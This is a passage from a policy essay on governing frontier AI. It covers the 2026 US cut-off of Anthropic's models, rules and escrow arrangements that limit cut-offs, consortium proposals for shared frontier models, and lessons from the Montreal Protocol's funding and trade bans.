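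The order was also far too broad to be a good penalty. Because it was based on each user's nationality, it forced Anthropic to cut off people the government did not want to exclude. A club could instead suspend access by country, as AI companies already do, or by customer.

The uncertainty continued after July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In October, the administration had still not published its framework for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

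### Did other countries move away?

The political reaction was immediate. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", The Decoder reported. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and called for European models and computing power. Indian commentators proposed a $5 billion annual fund and wider use of open models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026).

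Concrete steps were harder to find. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a European plan to triple data center capacity in five to seven years, but the Commission had announced it on June 3, before the order. The Commission had not settled how to finance the estimated €422 billion of investment. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defense, which would protect it from a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic but not from an order covering both companies.

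European executives had few alternatives. In *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026) that most businesses should reduce critical dependencies gradually while alternatives mature. In a survey Birchall cites, 43 percent of British organizations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty concerns when they decided where to run AI.

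Some developers did look to open models. The Information spoke to developers and executives who felt "burned" after building products on Fable 5 before it disappeared. But cost was also pushing them toward open models. When the order came, a million tokens of output (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) cost $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times the $3.48 price from DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

Usage figures do not separate the two causes. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese models accounted for more than 60 percent of traffic by August on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. But they had already overtaken American models there by the week of the order, so the order cannot have started the shift.

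Spending data from the payments company Ramp suggest a smaller change. Among its American business customers that pay for AI, the share using platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, adds that Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent. Foreign firms had more reason to leave than these American ones, but the available evidence better supports a change in plans than a mass departure.

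Even a modest change in plans could weaken the threat over several years. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might raise American leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to reduce their dependence. In the ten-state example, an alternative that preserves just 5 of the 12 would make the threat fail.

### How each side could cheat

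O'Keefe is right to worry that recipients could defect and keep the chips or weights. A state that enforces nets 4 a year, while one that takes the weights and quits gets 8.4 in the first year.

With a revocable service, the partner runs the risk instead. Suppose 5 of the 8 it gives up each year comes from an export market that it loses for good when it imposes sanctions, because its customers find other suppliers. Quitting would then save it only 3 a year. The provider could raise the price of access by up to 9 a year without giving the partner a reason to leave, and at that price the partner would lose 5 a year under an agreement that had promised it a gain of 4. Economists call this hold-up, and a government that foresees it will not sign.

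The exchange can fail even if the provider is not greedy. If a partner must keep enforcing during a cut-off, and thinks there is more than a one in three chance each year of losing access through no fault of its own, the access is worth less than 8 to it on average, and it would do better to stay out.

The provider can reassure the partner by letting it own part of the benefit. It can safely hand over assets worth up to 4 a year, since losing the other 8 would still deter the partner from quitting. With those assets, the largest price rise the partner would tolerate falls from 9 to 5, and its worst outcome improves from a loss of 5 a year to a loss of 1. Chips for running an open model in hospitals and tax offices would be a good choice, because the work there often doesn't need the newest model.

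The provider could hand over more as the partner takes on duties it cannot reverse. Once the partner has lost its export market, it would save only 3 by quitting, so the provider could transfer the weights and still deter it with the remaining threat of 3.6. I would still not use weights this way if the model could help someone build a weapon, because a single copy in the wrong hands could do more harm than the partner's enforcement prevents.

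### Rules that limit a cut-off

Businesses already use versions of several possible remedies, but the versions that would protect a state from another government are mostly proposals.

| Remedy | Whom it mainly protects | What exists | What does not yet exist for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice periods | The partner | Companies' notice before they retire a model | Notice that binds the provider's government |
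| Joint decisions | The partner | UN Security Council votes on sanctions | A members' vote before a cut-off |
| Reserved capacity | The partner | Reservations sold by cloud companies | A guarantee that survives an export ban |
| Weights in escrow | The partner | Escrow of ordinary software | A public escrow arrangement between states |
| Chips with renewed licenses | The provider | Government licenses to export chips | AI chips that stop unless a license is renewed |

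A notice period gives a partner time to find another supplier, but it also lets a violator keep its access after it stops enforcing. With six months' notice, a state that stops enforcing saves 8 in the first year and loses only 6. Over two years it saves 16 and loses 18, so the threat of losing access deters only a government that looks that far ahead. An agreement should therefore require long notice when a provider wants to change the terms and little or none after a proven violation.

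Emergencies are the difficult case because any provider that wanted to avoid giving notice could cite national security, as the order of June 12 did. Members could allow an emergency suspension but have it expire after 30 days unless they vote to extend it. The June order would have fit within that limit, so the rule would not have prevented that outage, but foreign customers would have known when to expect a decision.

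Joint decisions would make it harder for a provider to use access as leverage in an unrelated dispute, but a violator's allies could vote to protect it. To prevent that, the penalty for a proven violation could be automatic, with a vote required for every other cut-off. A harder problem is that Washington could order an American company to stop providing access even after a vote to continue it. The United States would have to bind itself by treaty not to do this, and probably change its export law as well.

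O'Keefe lists reserved capacity among the benefits members could choose. It would guarantee a partner country a fixed amount of computing power for running models, even at busy times. It would not have helped in June, because Fable 5 also became unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Capacity in the partner's own territory is more useful, because the partner could run a different model on it after a cut-off.

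### Escrow and shared keys

In software escrow, a third party holds a program's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. An escrow agent could similarly hold a frontier model's weights and release them only if the provider broke its promise.

Escrow distinguishes between the two kinds of cheating more directly than any of the rules above. A partner that stopped enforcing would get nothing from the escrow agent and lose the full 12. If the provider reneged, the partner would get weights worth 8.4 to it and could stop enforcing. The provider would lose both its customer and its control of the model, so it would have much less to gain from hold-up.

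This works only if the agent judges correctly who broke the agreement. If the chance that it releases the weights to a partner that had itself stopped enforcing exceeds about 48 percent, the threat fails, as with a weak lock. The provider would also have to keep sending new versions, or the stored copy would lose its value as a guarantee.

American law could reach the agent even in a neutral country. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions, it wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a license for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Re-export covers shipments from one foreign country to another. Under a similar future order, an agent in Switzerland might have to choose between breaking its contract and risking American penalties.

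Releasing the weights would also give up the monitoring that makes a powerful model safer to offer. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it responded to the Amazon report by adding a filter. It couldn't do either for a copy that another government controlled.

Sharing the key to a locked copy of the model would avoid a full release. With secret sharing, a cryptographic method known since 1979, five members could each hold a piece of the key, and any three pieces would unlock the model. The host could not keep the model running alone, nor could the provider stop it alone, since a shutdown would require three members to withhold their pieces. The key would need regular renewal, and the provider would still decide whether to supply updates. A determined host might break the hardware lock, so I would try this first with models that would do limited damage if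 the lock failed.

### Chips that need renewed licenses

Governments can now refuse to license a chip for export, but they can't switch it off after it arrives. A chip with a renewable license would check for a signed digital permit and stop, or slow down, when the permit expired. If permits lasted three months, a state that quit the agreement could use its chips at full speed for at most three more months instead of several years.

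O'Keefe calls on-chip controls speculative and cautions that nobody yet knows how well they would withstand a well-resourced attacker. They would also not affect the millions of chips already in use. A state could keep those chips for work it wanted to hide, and use licensed chips only where inspectors were likely to look.

Such licenses would make hold-up worse if the provider issued them alone. A country that lost its American model in June could still run an open one on chips it owned. If those chips had been licensed, the government that cut off the model could have switched them off too. Buyers who remember that might accept slower Chinese chips to avoid the risk, which would reduce the club's leverage over them. Permits from a joint body would be easier to accept, especially if the chips kept enough speed after a permit expired to run essential services. In the ten-state example, that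 remaining capacity could be worth up to 4 a year before it gave a state reason to quit.

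## Consortia that would give members shared frontier AI

A government that buys access from a foreign company can lose it overnight, as many did in June 2026. Several proposals would reduce this risk by giving governments a share in the supplier. Such a consortium could buy or build frontier AI for its members. It could also refuse its models to states that do nothing to enforce AI restraint, though few of the proposals include this condition.

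### Buying models together or building them

The least ambitious plan is the Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues model partly on Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programs to buy access from frontier developers or pay them to build suitable models. The main users would be countries the market serves badly, for example because no company has adapted a model to their languages. Ho and colleagues do not list members or give a scale of payments. They suggest the Collaborative might use its own models to monitor compliance with AI rules, so members might contribute to enforcement just by paying their share.

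*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would build its own models and stop everyone else from building equally powerful ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would have a single, highly secure laboratory, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The United States and China could champion it, and every other country could join. Members would support it collectively, but the proposal has no formula for dividing the cost. They would first receive scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share. They would get general-purpose models only if the laboratory found those models safe enough.

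Outside the laboratory, members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the limit to be lowered as training methods improve, and this would have to happen quickly. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the estimate CNAS cites. If the limit stayed the same, then after three years a run at the limit would match one that was originally 23 times larger, and anyone could legally train a model about as capable as GPT-4.

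Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a smaller group in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States would join with allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and with leading AI and chip companies. Their partnership would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project, commit money and order the next generation of chips in advance.
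2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains one frontier model.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partnership buys newer chips and trains a larger model every year or two.
4. It absorbs the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps for a time to nobody else.
5. It lets adversaries such as China verify what it is doing, without admitting them.

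Users in member countries could use the model through the partnership's API. Alternatively, a licensed company or agency in each country could receive the weights and offer access there. Inspectors would monitor the license holders, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors power stations that use enriched uranium.

Some middle powers would prefer a project that Washington does not lead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" pool their computing power, data and researchers. According to the Paris Peace Forum, which published the plan, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the plan, adds that most of the world's top researchers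 come from countries other than the United States and China. If so, these countries lack computing power more than they lack researchers.

On December 2, 2026, seven countries launched a project of this kind in Paris, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that will receive public computing time and €800 million from private partners over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

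Five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on data centers and other capital in 2026, according to figures cited by Brookings. That is about $1.9 billion a day, which is more than EFAI's initial funding. The laboratory may produce valuable research, but on this budget it probably can't offer members a model good enough to persuade them to enforce AI restraint.

### Paying by income or by use

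People often call a joint laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN charges its member states in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council regardless of how much it pays. Belfield values CERN mainly as an example of gradual investment, because its members decided on each larger accelerator separately. In 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years.

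CERN is a poor model for a club, however. Its founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, so outsiders benefit too. A frontier AI laboratory that published everything would have little to withhold from a state that broke its promises. Belfield also notes that particle physics has few military uses, which makes it far easier for rivals to share.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) favors Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Its first members were the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's share of the investment and votes was based on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic.

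For example, a member with a tenth of the traffic would supply a tenth of the capital, cast a tenth of the votes and pay a tenth of the charges. If charges brought in 150 a year and running the satellites cost 30, members would share the remaining 120. This member would pay 15 and get 12 back, for a net cost of 3. If Intelsat doubled its charges, the member would pay 30 and get 27 back, for the same net cost. As long as investment matched use, members had little reason to fight over prices.

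Now take a country with 10 percent of the members' combined income that accounts for 30 percent of their use of AI:

| | CERN's rule | Intelsat's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of the investment | 10% | 30% |
| Its votes | One, like every other member | 30% of the total |
| If its use grows | It pays the same | It invests more and gains votes |
| If it pays but stops enforcing restraint | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

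If an AI consortium adopted Intelsat's rule, a country that used the consortium's models heavily would gain influence over how it was run, even if that country let smuggled chips through its ports.

The United States started with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes, and the rules kept its share above half. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could then pass these decisions even if the Europeans objected. To get a quick agreement, the United States accepted that it would have less power later, and a permanent treaty capped its share at 40 percent from 1973.

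Belfield compares the allied partnership to the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which partners that paid more got more technology and earlier deliveries. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the program, even though it was a paying partner, because it had bought Russian air-defense missiles. A US-led AI partnership could presumably expel a member that failed to enforce restraint, but the United States would decide, and the member might not know the grounds in advance.

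### Owning shares in an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's structure and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models.

| Shareholders | Share of the project |
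|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, free of charge |
| Other countries and companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy frontier chips. They would agree to get the project's approval before training a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations.

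A country could be in good standing without joining. It would only have to show that it had not trained such a model without permission, and refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. It could then buy API access and would receive some of the free shares. The project would divide half of the free shares equally among countries and half by population. If the project earned $1 trillion in a year and all 193 UN members qualified, a country of 10 million people would get about $320 million.

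Money and API access are a generous reward for restraint, and most countries could earn them without changing their behavior. Forethought wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal the models or race to build their own. But a country in good standing could accept both and leave enforcement to everyone else.

### What members owe against an outside project

The plans say more about building AI than about stopping others from building it, although they differ in what they leave out.

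| Plan | Duty to act against outside projects | What happens to a member that pays but does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | None specified | Not stated; access might depend on accepting agreed AI rules |
| MAGIC | Deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to non-members and to members that break the rules | It might lose its own supply of chips |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Possibly join a separate agreement to deny advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation | No set penalty |
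| Forethought's AGI project | Implied: end AI-related trade with countries not in good standing | No set penalty; members vote on enforcement |

MAGIC has no formula for members' payments. It gives members a fairly clear duty to control exports, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not work out the rules needed to enforce the ban on large training runs. Forethought divides ownership to the percentage point but leaves the duty to enforce vague. Under its draft treaty, countries not in good standing lose AI-related trade, but the list of members' obligations does not include ending that trade. The list covers only money or services, the limit on training runs, and a general promise to follow the project's other agreements. The 2025 study of Intelsat leaves enforcement to future work.

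These duties go no further than denying supplies. None of the plans specifies what members must do if an outsider that already has enough chips starts a dangerous training run. The draft superintelligence treaty provides for sanctions and sabotage in that case, though it doesn't require most parties to take part.

The AGI project's voting rules would make enforcement depend heavily on the United States, which would hold 52 percent of the shares. Enforcing the treaty and deciding who is in good standing would each require two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block either. It might also be able to decide both alone. If companies bought all of the 23 percent of shares on sale, only the other 77 percent would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 percent of those votes. Forethought proposes requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders as a safeguard, but leaves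 this out of the draft treaty.

Unlike a company that sells access, a consortium can suspend a member's dividend as well as its access. This gives it an advantage, because losing the dividend hurts even a member that could get equally good AI elsewhere. But a dominant shareholder could use the same power to seize a small member's income on a pretext, so the treaty would have to define the enforcement duty precisely and let someone other than that shareholder judge whether the member had met it.

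Governments have so far treated sharing frontier AI and restraining it as separate subjects. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A joint laboratory would let such a body offer access to frontier AI to countries that cooperated with it.

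### When the joint project is the danger

A laboratory with a monopoly would face less pressure to cut corners, but it would also be the most likely place for a dangerous system to appear. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and would stop if it could not prove them safe. This relies on the laboratory to judge its own work. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend outside audits of every model above a threshold, with no exemption for an international laboratory. Another plan they review would let a joint laboratory train larger models than anyone else, up to a limit.

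A joint project could also speed up the technology that its members want to restrain. Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. It argues that a project far ahead of its rivals could pause at the most dangerous moments without being overtaken. That is a gamble, because the members would have to agree to stop just when continuing looked most valuable.

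Control of such a system could make its owners extremely powerful. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government-led project to become a de facto world government, because the company's government can monitor it and take it over. To stop the United States from seizing the joint project, Forethought proposes giving every founder a switch that could shut down the data centers. The project would also encrypt the weights and split them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The United States and the other four English-speaking founders would be one founder short of the six needed. These protections would work only if the country hosting the machines could not disable the switches or copy the weights while the model was running.

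### Theft, private companies and national ambitions

Every new member brings more people and computers that a spy could target. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let any country join the ban on outside training, but limit the most sensitive research to a few carefully vetted people. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 people, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. That project stayed secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union. Belfield points out that Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important Soviet spies on the project, was a British citizen, though several Americans spied too.

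Belfield would keep the computing clusters in the United States under American security. In 2024, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, and only the top two protect against determined states. Reaching those two levels could require windowless rooms, intrusive background checks and a ban on personal phones, which would slow research and drive away staff. Keeping the clusters in the United States would also leave allies dependent on machines the US government controls, and exposed to another order like the one of June 2026.

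Companies are a harder problem for the partnership than they were for Intelsat. In the early 1960s, the telephone company AT&T had planned a satellite network but had not built it, and the US government controlled the rockets. Private companies now own almost all AI chips and already sell frontier models. Belfield thinks nationalizing them would cost trillions of dollars or require seizing them, so the partnership would let them profit from its work. The plan's strongest way to bring them in is to give the partnership the newest chips first. The Netherlands, Taiwan and other chip suppliers would then have to help turn away some of their industry's best customers, which could cost them far more than their share of the project's budget.

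Members may still want models of their own. Intelsat at first barred members from setting up regional systems, but the permanent treaty created a procedure for allowing them. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and members privatized Intelsat in 2001. A member's secret AGI project could endanger other countries, whereas a rival satellite network only took customers from Intelsat.

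The proposals would allow some national development. MAGIC would permit specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans. Forethought would let a member train a model above the limit if the project approved it and inspectors could verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Belfield expects allies to prefer an American-led project to an expensive one of their own, and thinks they could gain some influence by threatening to leave. That preference has probably weakened since June 2026. The United States might have to give allies a say in any decision to cut off their access to keep them from building their own frontier models.

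## The Montreal Protocol: payments to join and trade bans on outsiders

The AI consortia exist almost entirely on paper, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 has combined shared benefits with exclusion for almost forty years. It pays poorer countries to take part and restricts trade with countries that stay out. Its members agreed to limit, and later to eliminate, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, and halons, which put out fires. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

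### The terms of membership

Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 16*, the Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A few small countries could not bring the treaty into force alone, and a large one risked little by ratifying early. The treaty took effect on schedule on January 1, 1989, with 29 countries and the European Community as members.

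The original Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. From 1993, it also barred developing members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, and an amendment extended that ban to every member. An outsider would therefore lose access to members' markets for its chemicals and appliances, and to members' supplies of the chemicals. Members also considered banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A club that tried to keep out goods designed with forbidden AI would have the same difficulty, because nothing in the finished product would show how it was designed.

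An outsider could escape the ban by proving that it obeyed the treaty's limits. It also had to obey Article 4 by refusing to trade with other outsiders. By the end of 1995, the treaty's compliance committee had examined data from 22 states seeking this exemption and accepted 13 (Victor 1996, *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*).

Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts. To qualify under the original Article 5, a country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. That ceiling left room for enormous growth. China had about 1.1 billion people and India about 850 million, so together they could have used about 585,000 tonnes a year, more than half of the 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs that the world used in 1986.

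The 1987 text promised developing countries help with new technology but specified no sum, and China and India stayed out. According to an Ozone Secretariat record, China, India, Brazil and Egypt were all working out in early 1990 what compliance would cost them. That June, the members agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it on the UN scale of assessments, and under *Article 10* it covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory spends $5 million switching to a new coolant and saves $1 million by doing so, its incremental cost is $4 million. When members can't reach consensus on the Fund, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries.

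The Fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. Negotiators had China and India in mind. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Membership reached 170 by September 1999 (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*) and is now 198.

Developing countries also won protection in case donors broke their promises. The amended *Article 5* states that their compliance "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate can notify the Secretariat, and the other members may not open a non-compliance case against it until they have met to decide what to do. None of the AI proposals gives recipients protection this strong.

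That protection may soon matter. From 1991 to 2026 the Multilateral Fund's three-year budgets totaled about $6.2 billion, including some money carried over from earlier periods. The 2024–2026 budget was the largest, at $965 million. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but the treaty's own experts had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The United States has also become a less certain donor. In 2025 President Trump proposed canceling American funding for the Protocol, as Schonhardt (2025) reported in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*.

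### Help before punishment

A member that suspects another of breaking the rules can submit written evidence. *Annex II* (1998) gives the Secretariat two weeks to forward the complaint to the accused country. A country can also report itself. An Implementation Committee of ten governments hears the case and makes a recommendation, and the annual meeting of all members decides.

*Annex V*, which the members adopted in 1992, lists three things the meeting can do: offer a country money, training and technology; issue a caution; or suspend the country's privileges under the treaty, including trade and access to the Fund. A 1991 draft would also have let members treat a violator as a non-party for a set period, exposing it to the full trade ban, but the final list leaves this out.

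Both sides had reasons to keep the procedure mild. Many developing countries had joined to escape the trade ban without knowing how they would make the cuts, and Victor reports that they distrusted any strong penalty. The United States had proposed an elaborate procedure in 1987 but became less supportive in 1990. It regarded its payments to the Fund as voluntary and did not want a committee to find it in violation for not making them. Governments avoided settling whether the payments were binding, and in its first five years the committee took up no cases of unpaid contributions.

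Threatened penalties still worked when they were specific and imminent. In 1994 the members decided to cut off funding to countries that failed to report how much of the chemicals they had used before the controls began. Mauritania still did not report, so the committee recommended removing its status as a developing country under the treaty. Mauritania sent the data within days. Reporting data was easy, though, and Victor doubts that such threats would work as well against a country that was trying to comply but struggling.

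### Russia and its neighbors

The treaty classed Russia, Belarus and Ukraine as industrial countries, so they had to end nearly all use of CFCs by January 1, 1996, and could get nothing from the Fund. Their economies had collapsed, and they owed the Fund half of its $119 million in overdue contributions.

In 1995 Russia asked the other members to give it, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland five more years to comply. The members sent the request to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as five countries reporting their own future violations and handled each one separately. Poland and Bulgaria had some chance of meeting the deadline. The committee told Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to submit plans for returning to compliance, found all three plans inadequate and asked for more detail. It did not mention the unpaid dues. Doing so might have discouraged the countries from coming forward.

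The committee had leverage because the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, would pay to convert factories in these countries only after the committee and the members had approved the plans. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its past consumption data, even for estimates, but it supplied the figures once the committee refused to approve a plan without them.

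Trade was harder to settle. The committee wanted Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to stop certain exports. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the chemicals, agreed, but Russia objected because it had hoped to earn foreign currency by selling them. The members adopted a vaguer text that stopped Russia from re-exporting through its neighbors but did not clearly forbid direct sales to developing countries. They recorded the decision as a consensus even though Russia dissented. Victor thought the ban would depend more on other countries' import controls than on Russia's lax export controls.

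Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after donors paid to close its factories. The procedure had turned an open violation into a supervised delay of about five years. The delay was tolerable because each extra year of production did limited damage to the ozone layer. An AI agreement could use the same approach for a country whose customs service cannot yet trace chips, but not for one that is training a forbidden model.

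The delay also led to smuggling. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of illegal shipments, and much of the supply probably came from Russia. DeSombre cites an industry estimate that up to 20 percent of the CFCs then in use came from the black market. She expected the problem to fade, because the buyers were mainly garages refilling old car air conditioners that would soon wear out. Demand for smuggled AI chips is more likely to grow than to fade.

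### Did the trade ban do the work?

Scott Barrett argued in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that the trade ban made a country's best choice depend on how many others had joined. Without the ban, a country could free-ride and might also attract CFC factories from countries that had joined.

Suppose a country earns 100 a year by exporting refrigerators, and joining would cost it 30 a year. If members buy a fifth of its exports, the ban would cost it 20, so it stays out. If they buy half, the ban would cost it 50, so it joins. Each new member adds its market to the club's, which makes staying out more expensive for the remaining outsiders. The entry threshold helps the club start large enough for this to begin.

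The rival explanation is that the most important countries wanted to stop using CFCs anyway. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country took part, the treaty's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Olson's theory of privileged groups predicts that a country in that position will supply a public good by itself. In 1997 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' early cuts in CFCs fit a model in which each acted only for its own benefit.

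American companies also had reasons to support a treaty. According to DeSombre, they expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. Those developing substitutes would gain a worldwide market. (An AI developer that expects tight domestic regulation might favor an international limit for the first of these reasons.)

The evidence weighs against one part of this explanation, the belief that substitutes were already available. DuPont, the big American producer, mostly stopped looking for them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Companies announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, and people bought them because law and taxes left little choice. By 1995 the American tax on CFCs was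 $5.35 a pound. Regulation therefore led companies to develop many of the substitutes, but this doesn't show that the trade ban was the part of the treaty that mattered.

Comparing groups of countries is a better test. Most rich countries phased out the chemicals faster than the treaty required, which a threat of lost trade cannot explain. The 22 outsiders that sent in data to escape the ban evidently cared about it. Victor attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the ban and the Fund together. China and India had known about the ban since 1987 but did not join until the members offered money, so the ban alone was probably too weak to move them. But the ban had not yet reached full strength, because the controls on products came later, and the two countries might eventually have joined without payment as membership grew.

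The Kigali Amendment of 2016 partly tests whether countries will join without an immediate trade ban. It limits hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and its ban on trade with outsiders does not begin until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The United States restricted these coolants under a domestic law of 2020, two years before the Senate approved the amendment, as *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* describes. Countries can therefore be persuaded to join without an immediate trade penalty, though many will have anticipated the 2033 ban, and developing countries also wanted access to the Fund's money for the new cuts.

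Each explanation probably fits a different group of countries. Private benefits were enough for the United States and probably for much of Western Europe. The trade ban brought in countries that used few of these chemicals but needed to buy them or sell products containing them. The largest developing countries could supply themselves, and they held out for payment.

### CFCs and AI compared

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few now develop frontier AI. But CFC factories used decades-old technology that China and India could master. Advanced chips are much harder to make, so a club could exclude outsiders from chips more effectively than the Protocol could exclude them from CFCs. Model weights are harder to keep from outsiders than CFCs, because one smuggled model can be copied any number of times, whereas a smuggled cylinder of coolant refills only a few cars.

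A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, because they could run on new coolants. For a country that gives up training its own frontier models, the nearest equivalent to those coolants is API access to someone else's models. This may be good enough for hospitals and schools, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to own the most capable system.

CFC consumption was also convenient to measure. It was defined as production plus imports minus exports, in tonnes, and scientists could compare countries' reports with the amount of each chemical in the air. This comparison still reveals discrepancies. In November 2026 members discussed a persistent gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a coolant by-product, and the larger quantity that seems to be reaching the atmosphere. By contrast, a secret training run leaves no trace that a monitoring station on another continent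 could detect.

The Protocol's trade bans on outsiders cost members little. Members were about to stop selling CFCs to one another anyway, and keeping out appliances made with cheap banned chemicals protected their own manufacturers. A ban on AI exports, by contrast, would take away growing sales from companies such as Nvidia. A ban on importing outsiders' AI services would be more like the Protocol's ban on appliances, since it would win customers for members' own developers, but those customers would pay more or get worse models.

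AI differs most from ozone-depleting chemicals in its military importance. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, and the treaty allowed exemptions for essential uses. But no country feared that a rival would conquer it by secretly keeping banned chemicals. A government may value a secret lead in AI far more than any trade or payments it could lose, and may suspect that other governments do too.

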